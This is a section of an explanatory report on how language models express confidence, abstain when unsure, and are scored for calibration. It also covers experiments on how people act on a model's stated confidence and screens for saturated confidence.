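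Abstaining when unsure works only if a model can apply a threshold to its own confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave 1,000 four-option factual questions to four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. In the first round the models had to answer, which let the researchers measure their confidence. In the second they could abstain. First-round confidence had about ten times as much effect on abstention as the other factors tested, such as the question's subject and wording.

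To check whether confidence was a cause of abstention, the researchers altered Gemma's internal state. They compared its state on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added the difference while it answered new ones. Gemma abstained less when they shifted its state towards high confidence, and more when they shifted it towards low confidence. In a final round, the models adjusted how often they abstained according to thresholds stated in the instructions.

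Kumaran and colleagues left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in the second round. Their result therefore applies to models that already abstain fairly often. Following a threshold also does not protect against confident errors.

### Radiologists and models on 200 scans

*Radiology's Last Exam*, or RadLE, is a set of difficult diagnostic cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. Its first version measured only accuracy, with one point for the exact diagnosis, half a point for a partly correct one, and nothing for a wrong one. On 50 cases, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported scores of 83% for four board-certified radiologists, 45% for four trainees and 30% for GPT-5, the best model at the time. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported 51% for Google's new model in *Gemini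 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

The second version, RadLE 2.0, came out in 2026 and penalises confident mistakes. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the rules. Each of 16 models diagnosed 200 cases and rated its confidence from 0 to 4, or said it didn't know. A right diagnosis at high confidence earned full points, a wrong one at high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. The maximum was 2,000 points, or 10 per case.

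The radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Someone who answered every case at full confidence would need to be right about 75% of the time to match the radiologists and 69% to match Fable 5.

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists, but it didn't get the highest score. For example, a hypothetical model that answers all 200 cases at full confidence and gets 110 right scores 10 × (110 − 90) = 200. Another that gets 100 right and 30 wrong at full confidence, and abstains on the other 70, scores 10 × (100 − 30) = 700. According to the lab, several of the tested models would have scored much better by abstaining more often. Open-weight models and models built for medicine tried almost every case and were often wrong, usually with medium to high confidence.

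The points rule sets equal gains and losses at high confidence, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds 0.5. That threshold is low for medicine, where a confident wrong diagnosis can do far more harm than a right one does good. A heavier penalty for confident errors might change the ranking.

The other limitation is that the scoring may not reward accurate confidence levels. If lower levels win and lose proportionally fewer points, a diagnosis with stake $s$ and chance $q$ of being right has an expected score of $s(2q-1)$. This is highest at the maximum stake whenever $q$ is above 0.5, so a model would score best by claiming full confidence even in a diagnosis with a 55% chance of being right. Unlike the Brier score, such a rule isn't proper. A high score would show that a model chooses well when to answer, but would be little evidence of whether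 a confidence of 3 means something different from a confidence of 4. The lab has announced a full paper, which may give the points for the intermediate levels.

RadLE 2.0 also ranks models by how well they hand uncertain cases to a radiologist, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on that measure. The Decoder reports that Meta had recently cut this model's rate of invented answers by nearly half, because the model declined to answer more often. So a different model led on each of the three measures, which were points, accuracy and handover.

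### Right and wrong answers from frontier models

A benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis makes the same comparison on general knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues, much as Kalai and colleagues do, that accuracy-based tests probably help explain why models remain unreliable on facts. The benchmark consists of factual questions from fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining leaves the score unchanged, and answering raises it on average when the chance of being right is above 0.5. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not right (wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions).

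In results from early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on accuracy.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

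Artificial Analysis gives both net scores, Fable's accuracy and Carbon's hallucination rate. The other figures are approximate and follow from the definitions.

Out of 100 questions, Fable gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one, for example when a user can easily check each answer and wants as many leads as possible. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 2. With a penalty of 9, Carbon would score about 18 and Fable −130. These scores assume that neither model changes its behaviour, although a model told about a heavier penalty might abstain more.

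Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but was not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. At a penalty of 9 points, it could still overtake Carbon if it got at least about 40% right.

The hallucination rate is misleading by itself, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. In September 2026, when Artificial Analysis used an older set of questions, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Small models tend to know fewer facts, so it probably achieved this by declining to answer nearly every question it didn't know the answer to, which would have been most of the test.

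Kalai and colleagues predicted that separate tests for hallucination would achieve little as long as the main benchmarks penalized abstention. The first year of results gives some reason to doubt this. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) counted Llama 3.1 405B's hallucination rate of 51% among the lowest of any model. By September 2026, two models larger than MiniCPM5-1B had rates of 12% and 13%. Nobody has shown that the benchmark caused this improvement. The most accurate model still gives a wrong answer on about two thirds of the questions it doesn't get right.

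### Selective prediction

An operator can decide when to abstain instead of leaving that to the model. In selective prediction, the model answers every case and attaches a confidence, and the operator accepts only the answers above a threshold. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's reject option, which formalized the tradeoff between error and abstention.

For a threshold $\tau$, let $N_\tau$ be the number of answers with confidence of at least $\tau$ and $W_\tau$ the number of those that are wrong. Out of $N$ cases in total,

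$$\text{coverage} = \frac{N_\tau}{N}, \qquad \text{error rate on accepted answers} = \frac{W_\tau}{N_\tau}$$

Lowering the threshold step by step and plotting the error rate against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. A useful confidence measure produces a curve that starts low and rises towards the model's overall error rate as coverage approaches 100%.

The report's first example had 60 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 12 were wrong, and 40 at 0.6, of which 16 were wrong. Accepting all of them gives an error rate of 28%, and accepting only those at 0.9 lowers it to 20% at a coverage of 60%. Accepting 60 predictions at random would leave the error rate at about 28%, while a perfect ranking would keep it at zero up to a coverage of 72%. Ranking by confidence therefore misses most of the possible benefit, which is consistent with the AUROC of 0.62.

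The curve depends only on the ranking, so correcting the overconfidence at 0.9 doesn't change it. An overconfident model can therefore be as useful to an operator as a calibrated one, if both rank their answers equally well and the operator chooses the threshold from verified results.

Overconfidence becomes expensive when the operator trusts the model's stated confidence. With the costs above, 20 dollars for an error and 2 dollars for a check, the operator checks only predictions with confidence below 0.9, and so accepts all 60 in the upper group unchecked. Correcting the 12 errors among them costs 240 dollars, while checking all 60 would have cost 120.

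Suppose the invoice system learned to give layout X a confidence near zero. In version B, where it misreads every invoice with that layout, coverage would fall to 96% and the error rate on accepted readings to about 1%. The company would lose no correct readings, since all 400 were wrong. In version A, where errors are random, the same change would send about 380 correct readings to a person and leave the error rate at 5%. Lowering confidence therefore sacrifices fewer correct readings when an error recurs than when errors are random, but the system has to recognise the pattern first.

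Tests on medical images suggest that a model's stated confidence often can't be used to decide which cases to pass to a person. *Answer or Defer?* finds that it fails for this purpose when vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, examine brain MRI scans. The paper also cites audits in which such models answered nearly every question and gave their wrong answers an average confidence of 0.82 to 0.97. A confidence threshold can separate errors like these from right answers only if the right answers have even higher confidence.

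Some models do not abstain even when they have no relevant information. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which models had to rate a breast scan but received a blank picture, an unrelated photograph or no picture at all, and could answer "none of the above". When rating how suspicious the scan looked, InternVL and Qwen chose that option 75% to 100% of the time. Lingshu chose it only for the unrelated photograph, and MedGemma, a model built for medicine, hardly ever chose it. Abstaining did not always reflect a clear judgement, since InternVL's confidence in "none of the above" was close to zero even when it chose that option with no picture.

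### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which is the same rule as in most tests and encourages the same guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model states a confidence $p$ after each answer and receives

$$R = y - (p-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty. A right answer with full confidence earns 1 and a wrong one with full confidence loses 1. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

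$$q - q(1-q) - (p-q)^2 = q^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer with the highest probability $q$ of being right and stating $q$ as its confidence, so it does not have to give up accuracy to be calibrated. For an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for claiming certainty.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. A model rewarded only for calibration could get a perfect Brier score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, a risk that Damani and colleagues see in earlier methods. Some proper scores would not work in place of the Brier penalty. The logarithmic score, for example, has no upper limit on its penalty. Under that score, an answer with an even chance of being right, given with an honest 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19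 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a data set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of trivia, science, mathematics and common-sense questions.

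| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets | AUROC on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, plus a second model that predicts its errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

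For the model that learned from right answers alone, the error rate, ECE and Brier score were all 0.37 on HotpotQA and all 0.46 on the other sets. These matching scores, along with an AUROC of 0.50, are what we would expect if the model claimed near certainty every time.

These runs also allow a comparison that the experiments by Xie and colleagues and by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not, because the runs start from a model that had not been through reinforcement learning and add only that. On the six other sets, accuracy hardly changed while ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Rewarding only correctness made calibration worse on those sets, but the model's stated confidence was already poor before training.

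Adding the calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 percentage points and reduced ECE to 0.03. On the other datasets, ECE was less than half that of the model trained only for correct answers, but seven times as high as on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration error remains large and that the model may still assign high confidence to several contradictory answers. The worse calibration outside the training data is consistent with what Yax and colleagues found when they trained models to predict their own errors.

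Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. The calibration reward lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy, and on other subjects from 0.49 to 0.25. The separate error predictor was as well calibrated on mathematics and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67, but was less well calibrated elsewhere. In another variant, the model first imitated written examples of how to analyse uncertainty. This lowered ECE on other subjects to 0.18, but accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model that learned from right answers alone. Damani and colleagues suspect that the imitation stage made the model forget things it knew.

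Asking a model to analyse its uncertainty does little on its own. When the researchers told the model trained for right answers to do this before giving a confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward reached 0.09 without the analysis. With the analysis it reached 0.03, but produced more than twice as much text.

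This reward never makes abstaining worthwhile, because even an answer with a 0.1 chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model reports that chance accurately. The model always answers and the operator chooses the confidence threshold, which suits operators who weigh wrong answers and abstentions differently. However, these results all come from one fairly small model. The method also relies on correct labels, as ordinary training does.

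### The price of doubt

Expressing doubt makes a model less useful when its answer would have been right. In Okutomi's test on factual questions, abstention cut GPT-4.1 mini's confident errors from 21.1% to 2.8% of the questions, but it also reduced the share of questions the model answered to 42.7%. Since the model had originally answered 64% correctly, it gave up at least a third of its right answers.

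The table of frontier models can be used to estimate roughly when it is worth looking up more answers to avoid errors. Suppose that a person looks up every question a model doesn't fully answer and accepts the rest of its answers. With Carbon, the person looks up about 37 in 100 questions, and 7% of the accepted answers are wrong. With Fable, the person looks up about 10 in 100, but 24% of the accepted answers are wrong. Carbon is the better choice overall if an undetected error is more than about one and a half times as bad as having to look up an answer. This is probably true in most professional work, but it may not be for casual questions.

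Underconfidence can be expensive too. Suppose a system reads 1,000 invoices and gets 95% right, but gives every reading a confidence of 0.8. If a person checks every reading below 0.9, all 1,000 are checked, which costs 2,000 dollars. Accepting them all would have cost 1,000 dollars for correcting the 50 errors. An operator who took the confidence of Hekler's newer image networks literally would also have checked many correct labels.

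These calculations assume that the person who takes over is always right. If that person is right with probability $h$, passing on a case improves accuracy only when the model's own chance of being right is below $h$, even before counting the person's time. On the first version of RadLE, radiologists were right 83% of the time and trainees 45%. A model with a 0.6 chance of making the right diagnosis should therefore pass the case to a radiologist but probably not to a trainee. The averages may even overstate the trainee's chances, since cases that are hard for a model may also be harder than average for people. Someone who uploads a scan to a chatbot at home may have no radiologist to turn to, so the value of "I don't know" depends on what that person does next.

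## How do people act on a model's stated confidence?

A person who receives a model's answer can accept it or rely on their own judgement. Suppose a model is right on 90% of one half of the cases and 50% of the other half, while the person is right on 60% of the cases in each half. Accepting every answer gives 70% accuracy. If the model's confidence is calibrated, at 0.9 and 0.5, the person can accept its answers in the first half and use their own judgement in the second, which raises accuracy to 75%.

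Miscalibration changes this result only if it moves the model's confidence past the person's own chance of being right. If the model states 0.7 instead of 0.5 in the second half, the person accepts everything and accuracy falls back to 70%. If it states 0.99 instead of 0.9 in the first half, nothing changes. The calculation assumes that people take the stated confidence literally and know their own accuracy, and neither is certain.

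### Calibrated, overconfident and underconfident advice

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to choose which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42 people, but its average confidence differed between groups.

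| Average confidence of the AI | Rate at which people adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy over answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated on average) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

A ten-point error in either direction therefore reduced accuracy by about five percentage points, or roughly 0.6 to 0.7 of the standard deviation between participants. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised its underconfidence. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

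In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants during practice whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave feedback on every answer. About three quarters now recognised the miscalibration, but their decisions did not improve significantly. The best response to an AI that overstates its confidence by ten points is to subtract ten points and otherwise use its advice as before. Participants instead lost trust in the AI's predictions as well as its confidence, and rejected more of its correct advice, although it was still right 70% of the time.

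*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on half the puzzles. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the researchers called the AI's confidence calibrated, and by only 2 points where they called it miscalibrated.

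The 18-point difference overstates the value of calibration. Fregosi and colleagues called a single case calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but calibration is a property of many cases together. Their experiment tested discrimination, because it compared confidence that was always higher for right answers than for wrong ones with confidence that was always lower for right answers. Everyone also received the same puzzles with the same advice, so differences in the puzzles' difficulty may explain part of the result.

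People in the experiment responded strongly to the AI's confidence label. Fregosi and colleagues compared how often participants kept their first answer with how often they switched when that answer was wrong and the AI was right. On their measure, 1 means that both were equally common. The value was 0.5 when the label was high and 6 when it was low, so most people ignored right advice that came with low confidence. Confident advice had less effect when it was wrong. People whose first answer was right kept it more often than they gave it up, even when the AI disagreed with high confidence.

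There is evidence that calibrated confidence isn't always best for the user. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which overstating an AI's confidence sometimes improved people's accuracy. This can happen when people overrate their own accuracy. In the example at the start of this section, a person who is right 60% of the time but believes the figure is 95% will ignore advice given with 0.9 confidence, and exaggerating that confidence to 0.99 would help. However, the exaggeration has to match the person's own error, and it would make a recurring confident error even more persuasive.

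### What people infer from a model's wording

Chatbots usually give an answer and an explanation without a confidence figure, so users have to judge from the text how likely the answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 people in the United States could do this. Participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all older models, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They could not see the probabilities the model computed.

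People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. Those probabilities contained useful information about errors that the explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. People gave higher estimates when the phrase was more confident and when the explanation was longer. The extra length didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, since their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the phrase.

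Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its computed confidence, by keeping only the estimates people had made when the wording and the confidence agreed. These estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also had to choose an answer themselves, matching the wording did not make their choices more accurate. They scored 51% with GPT-3.5 and 45% with PaLM 2, slightly below the models. When they rejected a model's answer, their own choice was right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

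A confident tone can also affect people in ways that a trust survey would miss. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant*, showed each of 800 people one moral judgement by a model, with its reasoning. Some of the reasoning contained a planted omission, contradiction or invented detail. Compared with a neutral tone, a confident tone reduced the odds that a participant reported an error by nearly 40%, which would lower a 50% chance to about 38%. It had almost no effect on agreement with the judgement or on stated trust. Omissions were the hardest to spot, and only 39% of participants shown one reported an error.

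Not every study finds that a model's confidence changes people's behaviour much. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers, and the quality of its explanation substantially changed the effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants rated their confidence in their own decisions on a seven-point scale. The ratings averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither these ratings nor how much participants thought they relied on the AI.

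### When people consult an AI that is wrong

Access to an AI can make people less likely to decline a question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers chose questions that it nearly always got wrong.

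In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they worked alone and 6% when they could consult the AI. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Three more experiments added a version in which people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing. The table shows the results of the last two experiments.

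| Condition | Declined, alone | Declined, with AI | Right, alone | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI advice always shown, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI advice always shown, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the conditions without money at stake in these three experiments, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly alone and 9.2% with access to the AI. The AI therefore encouraged guesses where people would otherwise have declined to answer, and also replaced correct answers they would have given without it. Money made people more careful, but in the version where they had to request advice, they still lost about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI, compared with about 3 cents without it.

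One experiment also measured people's confidence in their own answers. Without money at stake, those working alone reported an average of 30 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence was about right on average. Those with access to the AI reported 76 and got 10% right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the design rules out sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But following advice that turns out to be wrong can still be reasonable. Participants had no obvious way to know that someone had chosen the questions to defeat the AI, and a person who has found chatbots reliable on other questions has some reason to trust them on films. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test what happens when the AI is usually right. They also checked three newer models, which were often right on five of the six questions but all failed the sixth.

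The paper had not gone through peer review when IBM's publication Think reported on it. The article also says that the experiments offer no evidence on whether uncertainty labels would help. They show only the effect of having an AI's answer available.

### Trust after a confident error

In most of these experiments, people had little chance to learn from mistakes. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) followed trust over 60 rounds of a betting game. In each round, the player saw an invented question with a simulated AI's answer and confidence, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on that decision. The game then revealed whether the answer was right. The researchers collected about 18,000 rounds, which corresponds to about 300 players.

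The AI behaved consistently throughout for one group of players. For another group, it gave wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence in rounds 11 to 15, then returned to normal. After these errors, players in that group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first group, and made the right decision 78% of the time, compared with 89%. Their winnings per round also fell, from 5.2 to 4.0 cents.

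Players won less when they had seen more confident errors. From round 19 onwards, they won an average of 207 cents after no such errors, 158 cents after five and 118 cents after nine. A single error had no statistically clear effect on the size of bets. Players partly recovered their ability to judge the AI. Those who had seen nine errors were right in 72% of rounds up to round 40 and 84% after that, but they continued to bet less than those who had seen none.

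Five right answers given with low confidence reduced trust less than five confident errors did, but they lowered winnings nearly as much, to 4.2 cents per round.

The damage may be smaller with a more typical AI. The researchers described the normal behaviour of the AI in the experiment as calibrated, but they set its confidence between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Every answer above 55% was therefore right, and the AI was underconfident on average. A player who accepted every answer above 45% and rejected the rest would have been right in about 91% of rounds. The confident errors broke a rule that had worked almost perfectly, which probably made them more shocking than a calibrated system's occasional confident errors. The rule worked again from round 16, but players couldn't know that the errors would not return, so some caution was reasonable.

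*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people who learned the outcome of each prediction generally came to trust the AI more and perform better. But after following the AI had made their own result worse, they trusted it less on the next case and made larger errors.

### Do people learn which cases a model gets wrong?

If an AI fails on one recurring kind of case, the ideal response is to distrust it only there. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this by mixing trivia and mathematics questions and limiting the confident errors to one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type with errors and by 0.53 cents on the other. Players distinguished between the types, but their bets still fell more than half as much on the type without confident errors. Similarly, a clerk who finds that the invoice system misreads layout X might start rechecking other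 invoices, although 99% of those readings are right.

The players could see each question's type and learned the truth after every round. Patterns are harder to learn without such help. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) gave users an AI assistant for judging whether blood vessels in a video were blocked or flowing. The researchers tuned some versions to do better on one kind of vessel than the other. Afterwards, 72% of users said they didn't know or weren't sure what types of error the assistant made. Of the 33 users who had one of the tuned versions, apparently only 9 correctly named the kind of vessel on which it made more errors. Most thought it erred equally on both.

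One reason may be that people think of an AI as generally good or generally bad. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They learned its overall ability better than its particular strengths and weaknesses.

People who understand a recurring failure can work around it. In a combat game described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), researchers planted a fault that made the AI stop attacking in specific situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood the fault could lure enemies out of that corner before switching the AI on.

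### Number, phrase, record or no answer

Researchers disagree about how a system should present its uncertainty. People can compare a percentage with their own chance of being right, or with a threshold based on the consequences of an error. Fregosi and colleagues prefer labels because people interpret percentages differently. They point out that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium. But labels are ambiguous too, since "high" could mean 75% or 99%, and these call for different decisions if an error would be serious. Fregosi and colleagues tested only labels, while Li, Yang and colleagues tested only percentages. Both formats influenced people, but neither study compared the two on the same cases.

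A record of past performance could help people more than a confidence figure, but an overall record may be too general. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but their own accuracy after seeing its answers was only 49.8%. If the AI was about as accurate on these questions as before, accepting every answer would have worked much better. Explanations then raised participants' confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. People who were surer of their first answer were less likely to adopt a conflicting one from the AI.

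A model's record on similar cases gives people more specific guidance. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested this with 225 people in three kinds of task. Participants saw descriptions of how the model performed on particular subgroups of cases. The descriptions significantly improved joint performance in some of the tests, because people corrected more of the model's failures and relied on it more where it was accurate.

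The remaining option is to withhold doubtful answers. The film experiments give this some indirect support, since people who saw no AI answer were much more willing to admit ignorance. But withholding answers would harm people who know less than the model. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments scored 45% to 51% with a model's help, while people without special knowledge had scored about 35% on similar questions in earlier research. A compromise is to make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites evidence that requiring people to engage with an explanation before deciding reduces overreliance.

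On layout X, the system would express high confidence whether it used a number or a phrase, and it would not withhold any answers. Only a warning that it has misread this layout before would give the clerk a reason to check.

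## What is flat confidence, and how is it recognised?

The invoice system gives every reading the same confidence, 0.95. Confidence is flat when it hardly varies from one case to the next and therefore can't separate right answers from wrong ones. In version A, every invoice has the same 5% chance of error, so 0.95 throughout is still the best possible report. In version B, the chance of error depends on the layout, and flat confidence hides the differences between layouts.

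Flat confidence can be right on average or too high. If the model that got 72 of its 100 predictions right gave each one a confidence of 0.72, its ECE would be zero, but it would have no resolution, and its Brier score would be 0.2016 instead of 0.198. If it gave 0.95 every time, its ECE would be 0.23 and its Brier score would be 0.2016 + 0.23² = 0.2545. Lowering 0.95 to 0.72 would remove the overconfidence, but an operator still couldn't tell which predictions to check.

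A model's stated confidence can stay nearly the same across tasks even when its accuracy differs. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on reading charts and on answering questions from financial documents. On the charts, it was right 97.1% of the time and its average stated confidence was 97.9. On the documents, it was right only 82.9% of the time, but its average confidence was 98.5 and none of its 123 answers had a confidence below 90. A calibration test on the charts alone would have shown almost no overconfidence. The document test had only 41 questions, each asked three times. Its automatic grader also rejected some right answers, so the true gap between confidence and accuracy was probably smaller.

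Confidence can also be far too high without being flat. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a language model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures, mathematical statements nobody has proved or refuted. Its estimates averaged 0.617, but it solved only 9 conjectures (10%). It solved 6 of the 26 to which it gave at least 0.7, and 3 of the other 61. Its AUROC was 0.714, though nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. Someone could still use the model's ranking to choose which conjectures to try first, even though its estimates were too high overall.

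### Seven small models that were nearly always certain

Stated confidence is called saturated when it clusters at the top of the scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, measured how common this is in small language models. The study was preregistered, meaning its predictions and methods were publicly recorded before data collection. Seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered 524 trivia questions and stated their confidence as a percentage.

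Cacioli predicted that, on average, more than 60% of the stated confidences would be 95 or above. The average was 91.7%, and individual models ranged from 72.4% to 96.8%. Two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, never gave a value below 50. Most of the models answered between 59% and 76% of the questions correctly, so their accuracy didn't justify such high confidence.

AUROC ranged from 0.527 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.683 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the few confidence scores below the ceiling were somewhat informative. They could still be of little use. If 97% of a model's answers are at the ceiling and a person reviews only the rest, that person checks 3% of the answers when at least a quarter of all answers are wrong. Averaged over the seven models, stated confidence followed question difficulty moderately well, with a correlation of 0.50.

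The study has one author and used a single numeric prompt, on trivia questions only, with each model always giving its most probable output. It provides no direct evidence about larger models or more elaborate prompts. The software failed to extract a usable response in 19% of cases where the model was right and 10% where it was wrong. Counting these failures as saturated raised the average only to 92.7%.

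### The validity screen

Cacioli also put each model through a validity screen, which checks whether the model's confidence varies usefully before anyone calculates its calibration. The idea comes from personality tests, where psychologists first check that a person hasn't answered "true" to everything. Here is an invented model that answered 500 questions.

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
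| 95 to 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 50 to 94 | 45 | 44 |
| 0 to 49 | 5 | 6 |

The screen in the trivia study counts a confidence of 50 or more as high and anything lower as low. Its steps run in this order:

1. Count the distinct values. A model that uses fewer than three fails. Suppose this one used twelve.
2. Find the share of answers on each side of 50. A model with more than 95% on one side fails. Here 489 of 500 answers, or 97.8%, are high, so the model fails and the screen stops. The later steps show what they would have found.
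3. Check that there are at least five answers of each kind (high and right, high and wrong, low and right, low and wrong). The smallest count here is five, which is just enough.
4. Calculate the rate of low confidence on right answers. A rate of 50% or more fails, because a threshold would then reject most of the right answers. Here it is 5 of 350, or 1.4%.
5. Calculate the rate of high confidence on wrong answers. A rate of 95% or more fails. Here it is 144 of 150, or 96%.
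6. Check whether confidence points the wrong way, with low confidence more common on right answers than on wrong ones. Here it is less common, at 1.4% compared with 4%.

A model fails at step 4 or 5 only if there is also enough data to support the rate. At step 5, the lower end of the 95% interval must be above 90%, and here it is 91.5%. All seven models in the trivia study failed at step 2.

*Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), published in November 2026, corrects the procedure by treating the result of step 2 as only a warning. The original rule could fail an excellent model. If a model is right 97% of the time and gives high confidence to exactly those answers, 97% of its answers fall on the high-confidence side. The seven trivia models were much less accurate, so this flaw doesn't explain their failure.

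The new version also requires evidence that confidence tracks correctness, because models with random confidence had passed the old screen in up to half of the simulated runs. The trivia study's evidence for the screen's validity rested on a scoring error and a nearly circular comparison, and the new version withdraws it. A failing result therefore describes a pattern in a model's answers but hasn't been shown to predict how the model will perform in use. The 91.7% figure doesn't depend on the screen.

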